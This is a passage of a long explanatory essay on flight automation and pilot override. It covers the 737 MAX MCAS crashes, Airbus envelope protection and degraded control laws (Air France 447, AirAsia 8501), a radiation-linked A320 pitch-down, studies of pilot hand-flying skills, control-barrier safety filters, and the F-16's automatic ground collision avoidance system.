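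Three features of the design made that authority hard to use. First, MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so it could not detect an error by comparing their readings. Second, it could activate repeatedly. Each activation moved the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees in a little under ten seconds, and if the pilot trimmed against it, MCAS activated again after five seconds if the measured angle was still high. A pilot who undid 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement would be 2.5 degrees out of trim after five activations. Third, Boeing disabled, for MCAS, a feature of earlier 737s that interrupted automatic nose-down trim when the pilot pulled back on the column. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, but this change removed the override that a frightened pilot would use by instinct.

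Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the tailplane has less effect. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, but Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and begin to counter it within about four seconds, using the trim switches and, if necessary, the existing procedure for a runaway tailplane. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tailplane. As the NTSB pointed out in 2019, those tests did not include the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, or the other alarms that reading would set off.

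On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high from the start of the flight. The captain's column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain trimmed against it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to counter it. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard, as New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) recounts.

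The same aircraft had flown to Jakarta the previous evening with the same faulty sensor. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The override worked, but only one of the two crews found it, and neither had any information about the system they were trying to counteract.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the cutout procedure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used it less than a minute after the first false activation. The cutout switches stopped MCAS from moving the tailplane further but left it well out of trim, and the aircraft was accelerating with its engines near takeoff thrust. The air loads on the tailplane made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The pilots apparently restored electric power to the trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157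 people aboard died.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, until the FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. It acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and it cannot move the tailplane further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

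With two sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right. Detecting a disagreement is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft remains flyable without it, but the Airbus protections need a third sensor because they are meant to keep working after a single failure. Comparing two sensors also wouldn't catch a pair that had frozen at similar false values, as on the Lufthansa flight. The other two changes matter more in that case, because they limit the harm MCAS can do when its data are wrong.

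### JetBlue 1230 and an error inside the computer

False data can also arise in the flight computer itself. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without warning at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB account reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

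The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, and the investigators have published nothing to suggest that a protection overruled the pilots. An early NTSB notice, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026), gave the length of the pitch-down as four to five seconds and linked it to a probable switch between the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which drive the surfaces that control pitch and roll. JetBlue identified the second ELAC as faulty and replaced it.

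Airbus ruled out other causes and attributed the event to radiation, which can switch a single bit in a computer's memory between 0 and 1. It traced the vulnerability to one software version, L104, and warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive that required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, and the FAA did the same. For most of the roughly 6,000 affected aircraft, this meant returning to an earlier software version.

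EASA (2026) has since replaced the emergency directive with *AD 2026-0134* and attributes the susceptibility to a software update. The new directive keeps the original requirements, clarifies which computers they cover, and allows airlines to install other safe versions.

The source of the radiation is disputed. Airbus attributed it to solar flares in its alert. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, counters that the Sun was not producing a burst of high-energy protons that day and that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. A strong solar storm did raise radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times its normal level on 11 November, but this was twelve days after the incident. The source matters because airlines could reduce flying during solar storms, whereas cosmic rays arrive all the time and only a computer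 that tolerates them better can deal with them.

The particle strike is still an inference. Airbus reached it by eliminating other explanations, and a flipped bit leaves no damage to examine. New York magazine gives a detailed account of a cosmic ray striking the computer, but describes the resulting error first as a false angle of attack and later as a false climb. The NTSB has named the ELAC's software design only as a possible contributing factor, and had not published its final report by August 2026. The investigators of Qantas Flight 72 also considered whether a particle strike had triggered the unit's fault, but had too little evidence to confirm it or rule it out.

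The computers on Qantas 72 processed false inputs largely as designed. If Airbus is right, a computer on the JetBlue flight instead corrupted good inputs, so extra vanes would not have helped. The aircraft's protection against this type of fault was its second computer, which took over within seconds, before the pilots could have diagnosed the problem.

### Could the crew switch it off in time?

The crews on these flights had very different amounts of time, and different degrees of help in finding the right switch.

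| Flight | Removing the machine's authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, October 2008 | The crew had two minutes and no indication of which switch to use | 119 or more people injured |
| Qantas A330, December 2008 | 28 seconds, with a new procedure | No pitch-down |
| Lufthansa 1829 | 55 minutes, with help from the ground | 4,000 feet lost, nobody hurt |
| Lion Air, the evening before the crash | The crew used the cutout switches during the flight | Landed safely |
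| Lion Air 610 | The crew never used the cutout switches | 189 killed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Under a minute, but the tailplane was already out of trim | 157 killed |
| JetBlue 1230 | Another computer took over within seconds | 22 minor injuries |

Every Airbus crew in the table had a switch that would have removed the false data or the protection, and so did every 737 crew with MCAS. They mainly lacked a reason to choose it. The closest comparison is between the two Qantas flights in 2008, which involved the same airline and the same types of aircraft and fault. The main difference was that the second crew had a written procedure. It worked because it tied an action to a symptom the pilots could see, so they didn't need to understand spikes or voting. But two flights are weak evidence, and the second crew may also have been more alert after the publicity about the first.

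A slow diagnosis was more dangerous at low altitude. The Lufthansa crew had enough height to lose 4,000 feet and then spend most of an hour on the problem while the captain held the stick back. The problems on the two 737 MAX flights began within minutes of takeoff, when the crews had little height to lose.

An override also has to leave the pilot with an aircraft they can fly. On the Lufthansa A321, switching off one more unit immediately gave the captain normal control of the elevators. On the Ethiopian 737, the tailplane was still badly trimmed after the crew used the cutout switches, and they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. Boeing's redesign addresses this by limiting how far MCAS can move the tailplane before anyone intervenes, which helps even a crew who never find the switches.

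Quick overrides also carry a risk, because a crew can use one when the automation is working correctly. If pilots mistook a real approach to the stall for frozen vanes and switched off two air data units, they would lose stall protection when they needed it. The procedure therefore has to specify a symptom that a real stall does not produce, such as a nose that keeps dropping at high speed while the pilot pulls back. Even when the crew are right to switch the units off, they then have to fly without stall protection.

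## When the limits drop out and the crew must fly without them

Flight computers can turn off envelope protection without any action by the crew when the measurements it needs stop agreeing. The Airbus A330's flight computers compare three airspeed measurements, much as they do for angle of attack. If they reject one and the other two then disagree, they reject those as well and change to alternate law, which does not limit the angle of attack. They also change to alternate law if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, a sign that ice has blocked several probes at once.

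Dropping a limit is probably better than enforcing it with measurements that may be false, which is how Lufthansa 1829 lost 4,000 feet. But dropping it gives the pilots more freedom than they normally have, when the autopilot has just disconnected and they don't know which instruments to trust.

### Air France 447

An aircraft's Pitot probes face the oncoming air and measure its pressure. The computers calculate airspeed from the difference between this pressure and that of the still air outside. If ice crystals block a probe, the measured difference shrinks and the displayed speed drops, even though the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

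On 1 June 2009, this happened to an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It was night, the aircraft was at 35,000 feet, and the captain had left two copilots in the cockpit while he rested. BEA reconstructed the sequence in its final report of 2012:

1. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the aircraft changed to alternate law.
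2. The pilot flying pulled back on the stick and raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.
3. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. By 2:10:36 the left-hand display was correct again and showed 223 knots.
4. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound, and it continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees.
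5. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The angle of attack soon exceeded 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the ocean at 2:14:28, killing everyone aboard.

The climb was enough to use up the aircraft's margin. If thrust and drag balance, an aircraft that gains height *h* slows from V₁ to V₂, where

V₂² = V₁² − 2gh

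At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet, the true airspeed is about 460 knots, and a climb of 3,000 feet reduces it by roughly 80 knots. The actual loss was greater because the engines were at first producing less thrust than level flight required, and drag rose steeply as the angle of attack increased.

The aircraft's design made the stall harder to recognise. In alternate law, an A330 that lacks the thrust to hold its speed can slow all the way to a stall without any input on the stick, whereas the pilot of an older aircraft has to pull harder and harder to reach a stall. Regulators had accepted this behaviour because the protections of normal law make it harmless, so the design depended on protections that could drop out.

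The other feature was the stall warning, which stops when the measured speed is below 60 knots because the computers then treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid. During the fall, pushing the nose down could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by pulling back, which silenced it.

### What the crew knew about the lost protection

The message for a change to alternate law includes the words "PROT LOST", which is imprecise because the load cap remains. The crew received no message that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent, although this had caused everything else. The display showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the crew to think that the main danger was flying too fast.

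The pilot not flying announced the change in control law. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, this pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections". It is unknown how the pilot flying interpreted this. The BEA thought that the pilot flying might not have understood what the change implied, and might have shared a "common belief that the aeroplane could not stall". To a pilot who believed that, a stall warning would have seemed like another false alarm.

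BEA offered this as one possibility among several. The pilot flying may instead have feared an overspeed. He reduced thrust just before the stall warning, and later said "I have the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the speed brakes. The flight director bars, which had disappeared when the speeds became unreliable, came back with a command to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and the crew may not have noticed the stall warning at all. Neither copilot mentioned it, so the recording can't show whether either of them dismissed it because they trusted the protection.

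In earlier cases of unreliable airspeed, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning also considered it surprising and irrelevant. Faith in the protections may partly explain this, but there is also a simpler explanation. In alternate law at cruising altitude, moderate turbulence can briefly set off the warning without endangering the aircraft.

The copilots' training had not prepared them to tell the difference. They had practised approaches to the stall at around 10,000 feet, where the margin is much wider than in cruise. The exercises concentrated on how the protections work in normal law, and when the copilots practised in alternate law, they knew the warning was coming.

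### How two A320 crews lost their protection

Six months before the Air France 447 accident, an A320 stalled while its crew was checking that the stall protection worked. XL Airways Germany was returning the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, at the end of a lease, and on 27 November 2008 two pilots took off from Perpignan, France, with five passengers to test its systems. BEA found that angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet. Water had entered them while the aircraft was being prepared for repainting and had then frozen, according to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*.

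The same fault that later forced the Lufthansa A321's nose down at high speed disables the protection at low speed. The XL crew slowed down and waited for the protection to activate, but the angle the computers were using could not reach the threshold. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not know that ice had blocked the sensors.

FlightGlobal reported that Airbus specified an altitude of about 14,000 feet for this test and, for this aircraft, an airspeed of 123 knots. The XL crew did the test much lower. The aircraft pitched up to 57 degrees at 3,800 feet and slowed to below 40 knots. Barely 90 seconds after the test began, it rolled past the vertical, then dived into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

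This is the clearest case of a crew relying on a protection that wasn't there, but the test required them to rely on it up to a point. Their mistake was to keep slowing down after the protection should have come on, when they were too low to recover. The case is weak evidence of how airline pilots behave on ordinary flights.

An action by the crew disabled the protections on AirAsia Flight 8501. On 28 December 2014, the A320 was flying from Surabaya, Indonesia, to Singapore with 162 people aboard when a fault message about its rudder travel limiter appeared four times. DW attributed the fault to a cracked solder joint. The fault had occurred 23 times in the previous year, according to Aviation Today's *AirAsia Flight 8501 Crash Caused by Pilot Error, Rudder Units* (2015).

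The first three times, the crew followed the prescribed procedure and reset two computers with switches on the overhead panel. The fourth time, they reset the computers' circuit breakers instead. The captain had seen an engineer do this on the ground three days earlier, according to an account that the Radschool Association reprinted. Doing it in flight disabled both computers. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the aircraft changed to alternate law.

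The rudder on AirAsia QZ8501 moved two degrees to the left, and the aircraft began to roll. Neither pilot moved a sidestick for nine seconds, and the bank reached 54 degrees, according to Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash*. One pilot told the other to "pull down", which was ambiguous because pulling the stick raises the nose. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and fell into the Java Sea, killing everyone aboard.

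In this case the flight computers had not rejected any false airspeeds or angles. The crew were trying to clear a recurring message and removed the protections as a side effect. Crews such as Lufthansa 1829's needed a faster way to switch a protection off, but Flight 8501 is a reason to keep pilots from doing so by accident.

### Have pilots lost the skills they need?

Once the protections have gone, the crew need to fly by hand and work out what has failed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both abilities in 16 airline pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation.

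The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even though only two of them ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with hand-flying. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error.

The researchers also blocked the simulated speed probes, so every airspeed display was wrong, and disabled the system that normally reports the fault. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

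Pilots who reported more mind-wandering during the session also had more stall warnings (correlation of 0.76). That fits the idea that pilots lose skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. However, the study tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it can't show that automation weakened the pilots' skills.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand-flying. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand, and their accuracy differed with fleet and rank, which the study used as measures of practice. But long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so any lack of practice could come from their schedules as much as from the autopilot.

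Hand-flying may not keep pilots alert to faults. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft with a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice. When flying by hand, the pilots noticed the ice slightly sooner, though this result was marginal, and they noticed the engine failure no sooner. Some noticed late because they had been correcting for the problem without realising it.

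Evidence from airlines is more worrying but less rigorous. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a talk by the training specialist Sunjoo Advani, who described a senior instructor struggling to fly straight and level in direct law. At one airline, 25 to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, a habit that has been a concern since the crash of Flight 587. Advani surveyed training managers and chief pilots at about two dozen airlines, and 30% of them admitted to knowing little about how well their pilots fly by hand. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization also found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak at basic hand-flying.

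### How often automation surprises pilots

An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of these put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or height, or about one every three years per pilot.

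Pilots often can't explain what surprised them. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, described five unexpected events to 202 airline pilots. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event.

*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) used the Dutch survey to test whether surprises come from complacency, meaning too much trust in the automation, or from the difficulty of making sense of a complex system. It favours the second explanation. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation, whereas the complacency theory predicts that even one failure would reduce trust considerably. Most pilots had also noticed the surprise without help from an alarm or a colleague.

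This is weaker evidence against complacency than it looks. Pilots listed excessive trust as a cause in 38 cases, which the study reports as 12% of all 315 causes, but that is 21% of the 180 surprises. Pilots may also be poor judges of their own complacency, and a pilot too complacent to notice a problem would have had no surprise to report.

### Does protection make pilots careless?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns autopilots, flight management computers and other systems that do the pilot's work. It may not apply to envelope protection, which can leave the pilot flying by hand and act only near the limits. A pilot might hand-fly an A320 every day and never practise avoiding a stall without help, while a 747 pilot might leave almost everything to the autopilot but know that the aircraft won't prevent a stall.

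Casner and colleagues measured one form of inattention in 747-400 pilots, who reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. This is evidence about the autopilot, not about Airbus-style hard limits, which the 747-400 does not have.

The same experiment offers an indirect comparison with Air France 447. The 747 pilots also followed false airspeeds towards a stall, so pilots can make that mistake without a hard limit to rely on. But 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning, while the A330 pilot kept pulling. This difference is consistent with long experience of a hard limit weakening a pilot's response to the warning, but it could equally result from the 747's shaking control column, which is harder to miss than a synthetic voice, or from the 747 pilots knowing they were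 in a simulator.

A proper test would compare pilots who had flown for years with hard limits to pilots who had flown for years without them, matched for autopilot use, and give both groups an unexpected approach to the stall in an unprotected aircraft. None of these studies does that. The Delft simulator trials checked whether pilots took more risk when given added safety and found no sign of it, but they tested force cues in the stick rather than hard limits.

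Even if protection does weaken pilots' skills, it may still prevent more stalls than it causes. Suppose that it prevents every stall while it is working, that it is absent in a share *q* of the emergencies that could lead to a stall, and that pilots who are used to it are *r* times as likely as other pilots to stall without it. Protection then reduces the total number of stalls as long as

q × r < 1

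If the protection is absent in 1% of these emergencies, pilots would have to become 100 times worse to cancel the benefit, but only four times worse if it is absent in 25%. The true share of emergencies without the protection is probably much larger than the share of flying time spent in alternate law, because a fault such as blocked probes removes the protection and creates the emergency at the same time.

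Airbus's accident rates suggest that the benefit outweighs the harm, but they cover a ten-year period that began after the Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 accidents.

### Training for the degraded modes

Airlines can train pilots to fly without the protections. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended regular exercises in hand-flying near the stall, including at high altitude, and training in all the control laws an aircraft can fall back to. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revised safety bulletin, addresses hand-flying more generally, but its recommendations are not mandatory. According to Halldale, some airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying with passengers aboard, and pilots avoid it for fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their deviations.

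The measured benefits of practice are modest so far. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better with the failed instruments than the other nine. The groups were small, and the practice may have covered only a few familiar faults. Air France 447's copilots had trained for unreliable airspeed a few months before the accident, but in a scenario without the many messages they received over the Atlantic.

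Airlines can also train pilots to manage the shock. One large European airline teaches a "reset" in which pilots announce it, sit back, breathe slowly, relax their shoulders and arms, and check on the other pilot. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 of the airline's roughly 3,500 pilots. Of the 217 who had experienced startle or surprise in flight, 89% felt better prepared because of the method, but only 85 (39%) had used it, and 71 of those rated it moderately or very useful. The survey recorded volunteers' opinions and did not measure how they flew. Earlier simulator studies reviewed in the paper found that similar methods improved how pilots gathered information and made decisions, though pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

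A common reason for not using the reset was the urge to act quickly. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the startle paradox, because the method is hardest to apply in the situations where it would help most. The airline also has crews do the reset after they have the flight path under control, which the crew of Air France 447 never achieved. They had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning, and they first pulled the nose up almost immediately.

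Better displays might help a crew in that position more than another procedure. An A330's computers measure the angle of attack, but the cockpit did not display it. The BEA asked regulators to consider requiring an indicator, which would let a crew see how close they were to a stall even when every airspeed reading was in doubt.

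## Systems that step in only at the last moment

Envelope protection is on throughout a normal flight, so pilots can come to rely on it. Other systems take control only when an accident is imminent. They restrict the operator far less than a permanent limit does, but when they act, the operator has little time to correct them.

### The smallest change that keeps a margin

Control engineers describe many such systems as safety filters. A safety filter is an algorithm that passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. As before, let *u* be the operator's command and *v* the command that reaches the machinery. The designer also defines a safety margin *h*, which is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. At every moment the filter picks the *v* closest to *u* that satisfies

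ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a constant that the designer chooses, not the angle of attack. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. A function *h* that makes this possible is called a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory.

Suppose an operator is driving a robot towards the edge of a platform, with a stick that commands its speed. The margin is the distance *x* to the edge, which shrinks at the speed *v*, so the condition becomes

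v ≤ αx

If α is 0.5 per second, the robot can approach the edge at no more than half its remaining distance per second. At 40 metres the limit is 20 m/s, so a request for 14 m/s passes unchanged. At 20 metres the limit is 10 m/s, and the filter reduces the same request to 10. If the operator keeps requesting 14, the robot slows as it gets closer. Two seconds after the 20-metre point it is 7.4 metres from the edge, and after ten seconds it is 13 centimetres away. In theory it never reaches the edge. The filter never interferes with a command to back away.

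The constant α determines how late the filter acts. With α at 2 per second, the filter would leave a request for 14 m/s unchanged until the robot was 7 metres from the edge, but the robot would then have to slow down four times as sharply.

Airbus's software contained almost the same test before the accident at Bilbao. If the margin is the gap between the measured angle of attack and the threshold, and α is 1 per second, then with the stick well back, the A320's protection came on exactly when this condition failed. A filter would have reduced the pilots' command just enough to satisfy the condition and restored it as soon as the gust passed. The A320 instead changed to another control law and stayed in it until a pilot pushed the stick forward.

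### When the brakes have limits

A real vehicle can't slow from 14 m/s to 10 m/s instantly. A car's pedals control its acceleration, so whichever one the driver presses, the distance to an obstacle initially keeps shrinking at the car's current speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that a filter can't enforce the condition directly when the command has no immediate effect on how fast the margin changes.

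One solution is to subtract the car's stopping distance from the margin:

h = x − V²/(2b)

where V is the car's speed and *b* its hardest braking. The condition then limits the acceleration *a* that the driver can command:

a ≤ b × (αh/V − 1)

A car travelling at 14 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop. The table compares this filter with a "last-resort" filter, which does nothing until the stopping distance equals the distance left and then brakes as hard as it can. Each row assumes the car is still travelling at 14 m/s.

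| Distance left | Filter with α = 0.5 per second | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Acceleration up to 4.5 m/s² | No restriction |
| 42 m | Constant speed, no acceleration | No restriction |
| 28 m | Braking of at least 3.5 m/s² | No restriction |
| 20 m | Braking of at least 5.5 m/s² | No restriction |
| 14 m | Braking of 7 m/s² | Braking of 7 m/s² |

Both filters stop the car in time. The last-resort filter leaves the driver in full control for longer and then removes all of that control at once, while the smoother one intervenes earlier and less strongly at each moment. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) write in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that one established family of filters typically intervenes only at the boundary. Their design adds a single parameter that sets how aggressively the filter intervenes.

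At 10 metres and 14 m/s, neither filter can help, because the car can't brake hard enough to stop in time. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study cases like this, where no available command satisfies the safety condition. They derive tests that designers can use to check in advance where a solution exists. A filter designed without this check may fail in the worst emergencies, even if it works everywhere else.

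### Eighty-three drivers in a racing simulator

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) tested how the two kinds of filter feel to a human driver. Its 83 volunteers, recruited at a university, used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower car. One group of 29 had a last-resort filter that ignored the driver's command once it took over. Another 29 had a "human-centered" filter that stayed as close to the command as it could. The remaining 25 had no help. Everyone was told that they might get AI assistance, so that this belief alone would not favour one group.

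The researchers trained neural networks for more than three weeks to estimate the margin, without using the simulator's equations of motion. For each situation and command, the network predicted how close the car would come to the track edge or the other car if it drove as safely as possible from then on. The human-centered filter ran 30 times a second and allowed this predicted margin to shrink by at most 30% in one step. On-screen arrows showed both assisted groups how the filter was changing their steering, throttle and braking.

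Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in the assigned condition, and five more without help. The human-centered filter reduced failures (leaving the track or hitting the other car) to nearly zero, significantly fewer than among unassisted drivers. Most of the reduction was in leaving the track. Collisions also fell, but not significantly. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

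The filters differed more in how they affected the driver. The human-centered filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's inputs much less, by an average of 0.184 against 0.305, where each input runs from −1 to 1. Drivers with the human-centered filter reported feeling significantly more in control and found the drive smoother. They were also more satisfied than either of the other groups. In the last-resort group, the feeling of control fell when the filter was switched on. This suggests that drivers mind one large correction more than several small ones, although the filters also differed in smoothness, so size may not fully explain the results.

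Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise human agency, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Unassisted drivers reported the most control, although the difference between them and the human-centered group was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the study had a good chance of detecting only a fairly large difference, of around three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

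The filter also departed from the mathematical ideal, which is to search all possible commands for the safe one closest to the driver's. Errors in the neural network made that search unsatisfactory, so the researchers limited it to commands between the driver's and those of a separately trained emergency driver. This worked well in the simulator, but it means the theoretical guarantee depends on a learned estimate known to contain errors.

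### How an F-16 avoids the ground

The US Air Force has used a last-resort system in operational fighters since 2014. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a flyable aircraft hits the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. These accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Hard turns can make a fighter pilot pass out by draining blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning or a stiffer control stick.

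The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) needs no new sensors. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA presentation from 2009, describes how it works:

1. The computer locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of terrain heights.
2. It scans the area that the aircraft could reach and keeps the highest point at each distance. This turns the landscape into a simple side-on profile.
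3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb, and takes account of the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
4. While that path clears the profile, the system does nothing. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot flies the recovery, as described by Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.
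5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot has control again.

The computer is therefore checking whether the pilot still has a way out, which is different from checking how close the ground is. The formula given earlier for the height lost in pulling out of a vertical dive extends to a dive at any angle θ:

h = (V²/g) × ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

where *h* is now the height lost and *n* the load in g. At 450 knots in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull takes about 1,270 feet. The aircraft also descends about 540 feet for every second it spends rolling upright first. At 2 g, the pull alone would take 4,600 feet, and the system would have to interrupt the pilot much earlier. A fighter can afford a late intervention because it can turn so sharply.

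Test teams measured the system's margin in seconds, because a safe height depends on speed and dive angle. This margin, called "available reaction time", is how much longer the system could have waited and still recovered the aircraft. The teams began with test runs that left at least four seconds and worked down to no less than 1.5. According to Air Combat Command, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in development tests that ended in 2010. The rule used earlier for events that have not happened puts the failure rate below about one in 550, at least under test conditions.

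### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked their requirements, and the system's main purpose came last. Skoog lists them in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system may manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

This order means the system must sometimes do nothing when it might have helped. For example, it should not move the aircraft if its data look unreliable.

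The second rule outranks the third because a pilot can disable a system that interferes too often. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above the recovery itself. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, report that pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too frequently. If a system could prevent 99% of collisions but annoyed a fifth of pilots into turning it off, it would prevent only 79%, fewer than a system that could prevent 90% and never annoyed anyone.

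Waiting also helps separate mistakes from justified exceptions. Fighter pilots have many good reasons to dive towards a hill, so a system that stopped every dive would often be wrong. But they have almost no reason to continue past the last point from which the aircraft can recover. A late trigger therefore makes *p* in the earlier inequality, the share of blocked attempts that are justified, very small. This is why people who care a great deal about their authority can accept a complete takeover, the strongest form of restriction.

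The pilot can stop an automatic recovery at any time, according to Airforce Technology. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR reports that the test team at first made sure the pilot could always override the system, because pilots insisted on final authority, but that extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. An override that responds to any pressure on the stick would be dangerous, because a disoriented pilot may be pulling the wrong way and an unconscious one may be slumped against the controls.

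F-16 pilots can also choose to give the system control. A pilot who is conscious but has lost track of which way is up can manually trigger an automatic recovery before the computer detects a need to act.

### Lives saved and pilots' trust

In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. AFRL had earlier counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 collisions with the ground.

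These saves are better evidence than most claims about prevented accidents. When the protection came on in the A321 near Paris, the captain was awake and might have recovered without it. In 2016, by contrast, Auto GCAS pulled an F-16 out of a dive while its trainee pilot was unconscious, and little else could have saved the pilot. Some of the other cases may be less clear, because a disoriented pilot can regain their bearings in the last second.

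More air forces are adopting the system. The F-35 got it in 2019, and Aviation Week reported that the US Navy is to install it on two types of carrier aircraft. Israel's F-16s will get it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

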